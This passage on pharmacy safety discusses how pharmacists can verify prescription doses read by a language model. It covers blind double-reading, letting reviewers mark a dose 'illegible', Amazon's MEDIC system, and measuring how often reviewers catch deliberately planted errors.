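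How much a second reader helps depends on the handwriting. The 15 clinicians in Bloemfontein could form 105 pairs. Both readers would have made the tenfold lorazepam error in only 3 of those pairs, so two independent readings would almost always have exposed it. For the cefuroxime dose that most of the group misread, 45 pairs would have agreed on the wrong value. Adding a third reader and taking a majority vote would have made a wrong result more likely.

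When the handwriting looks more like the wrong dose than the intended one, reviewers need a source other than the page. The patient's earlier prescriptions may help, but the prescriber is the best source. Calling takes much longer than rereading, and some pharmacists hesitate to do it. Software could reduce that reluctance by sending the prescriber the cropped image and a request for the dose, without suggesting an answer, because a plausible number can sway the prescriber too.

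For dosing fields, it is probably best to hide the model's value while the pharmacist reads the dose, then compare the two readings automatically, with a call if they disagree or the pharmacist can't read the dose. The pharmacist must be able to enter "illegible". If the form accepts only a number, the pharmacist has to guess, and a guess that happens to match the model's reading will look like confirmation.

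### Counting the errors that reviewers miss

Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC system, published in 2024, is an early example of a language model that processes medication instructions and withholds its output when safety checks fail. It read typed directions rather than handwriting. Amazon reported fewer near-misses (errors caught before they reach the patient) when it used the system.

A drop in near-misses is a hopeful sign, but a pharmacy can't judge a review process by near-misses alone, because the count also depends on how well people catch errors. Suppose a pharmacy makes 100 errors and staff catch 90, so 10 reach patients. A new system cuts the errors to 70, but staff trust it more and catch only 80% of them. Near-misses fall from 90 to 56, while the errors that reach patients rise from 10 to 14. There is no sign that this happened at Amazon.

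A more direct test is to plant known errors. The pharmacy takes doses that the prescribers have confirmed, changes some of the model's readings to plausible wrong ones, and mixes them into a reviewer's work on a training copy of the system, where they can't reach a patient. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The planted errors should include missing decimal points and look-alike drugs at real strengths, because obvious misspellings such as "Aduice" are easy to catch. The pharmacy could also randomly assign reviewers to see the model's reading, its reading with a confidence score, or no reading, to find out which display leaves the fewest wrong doses.
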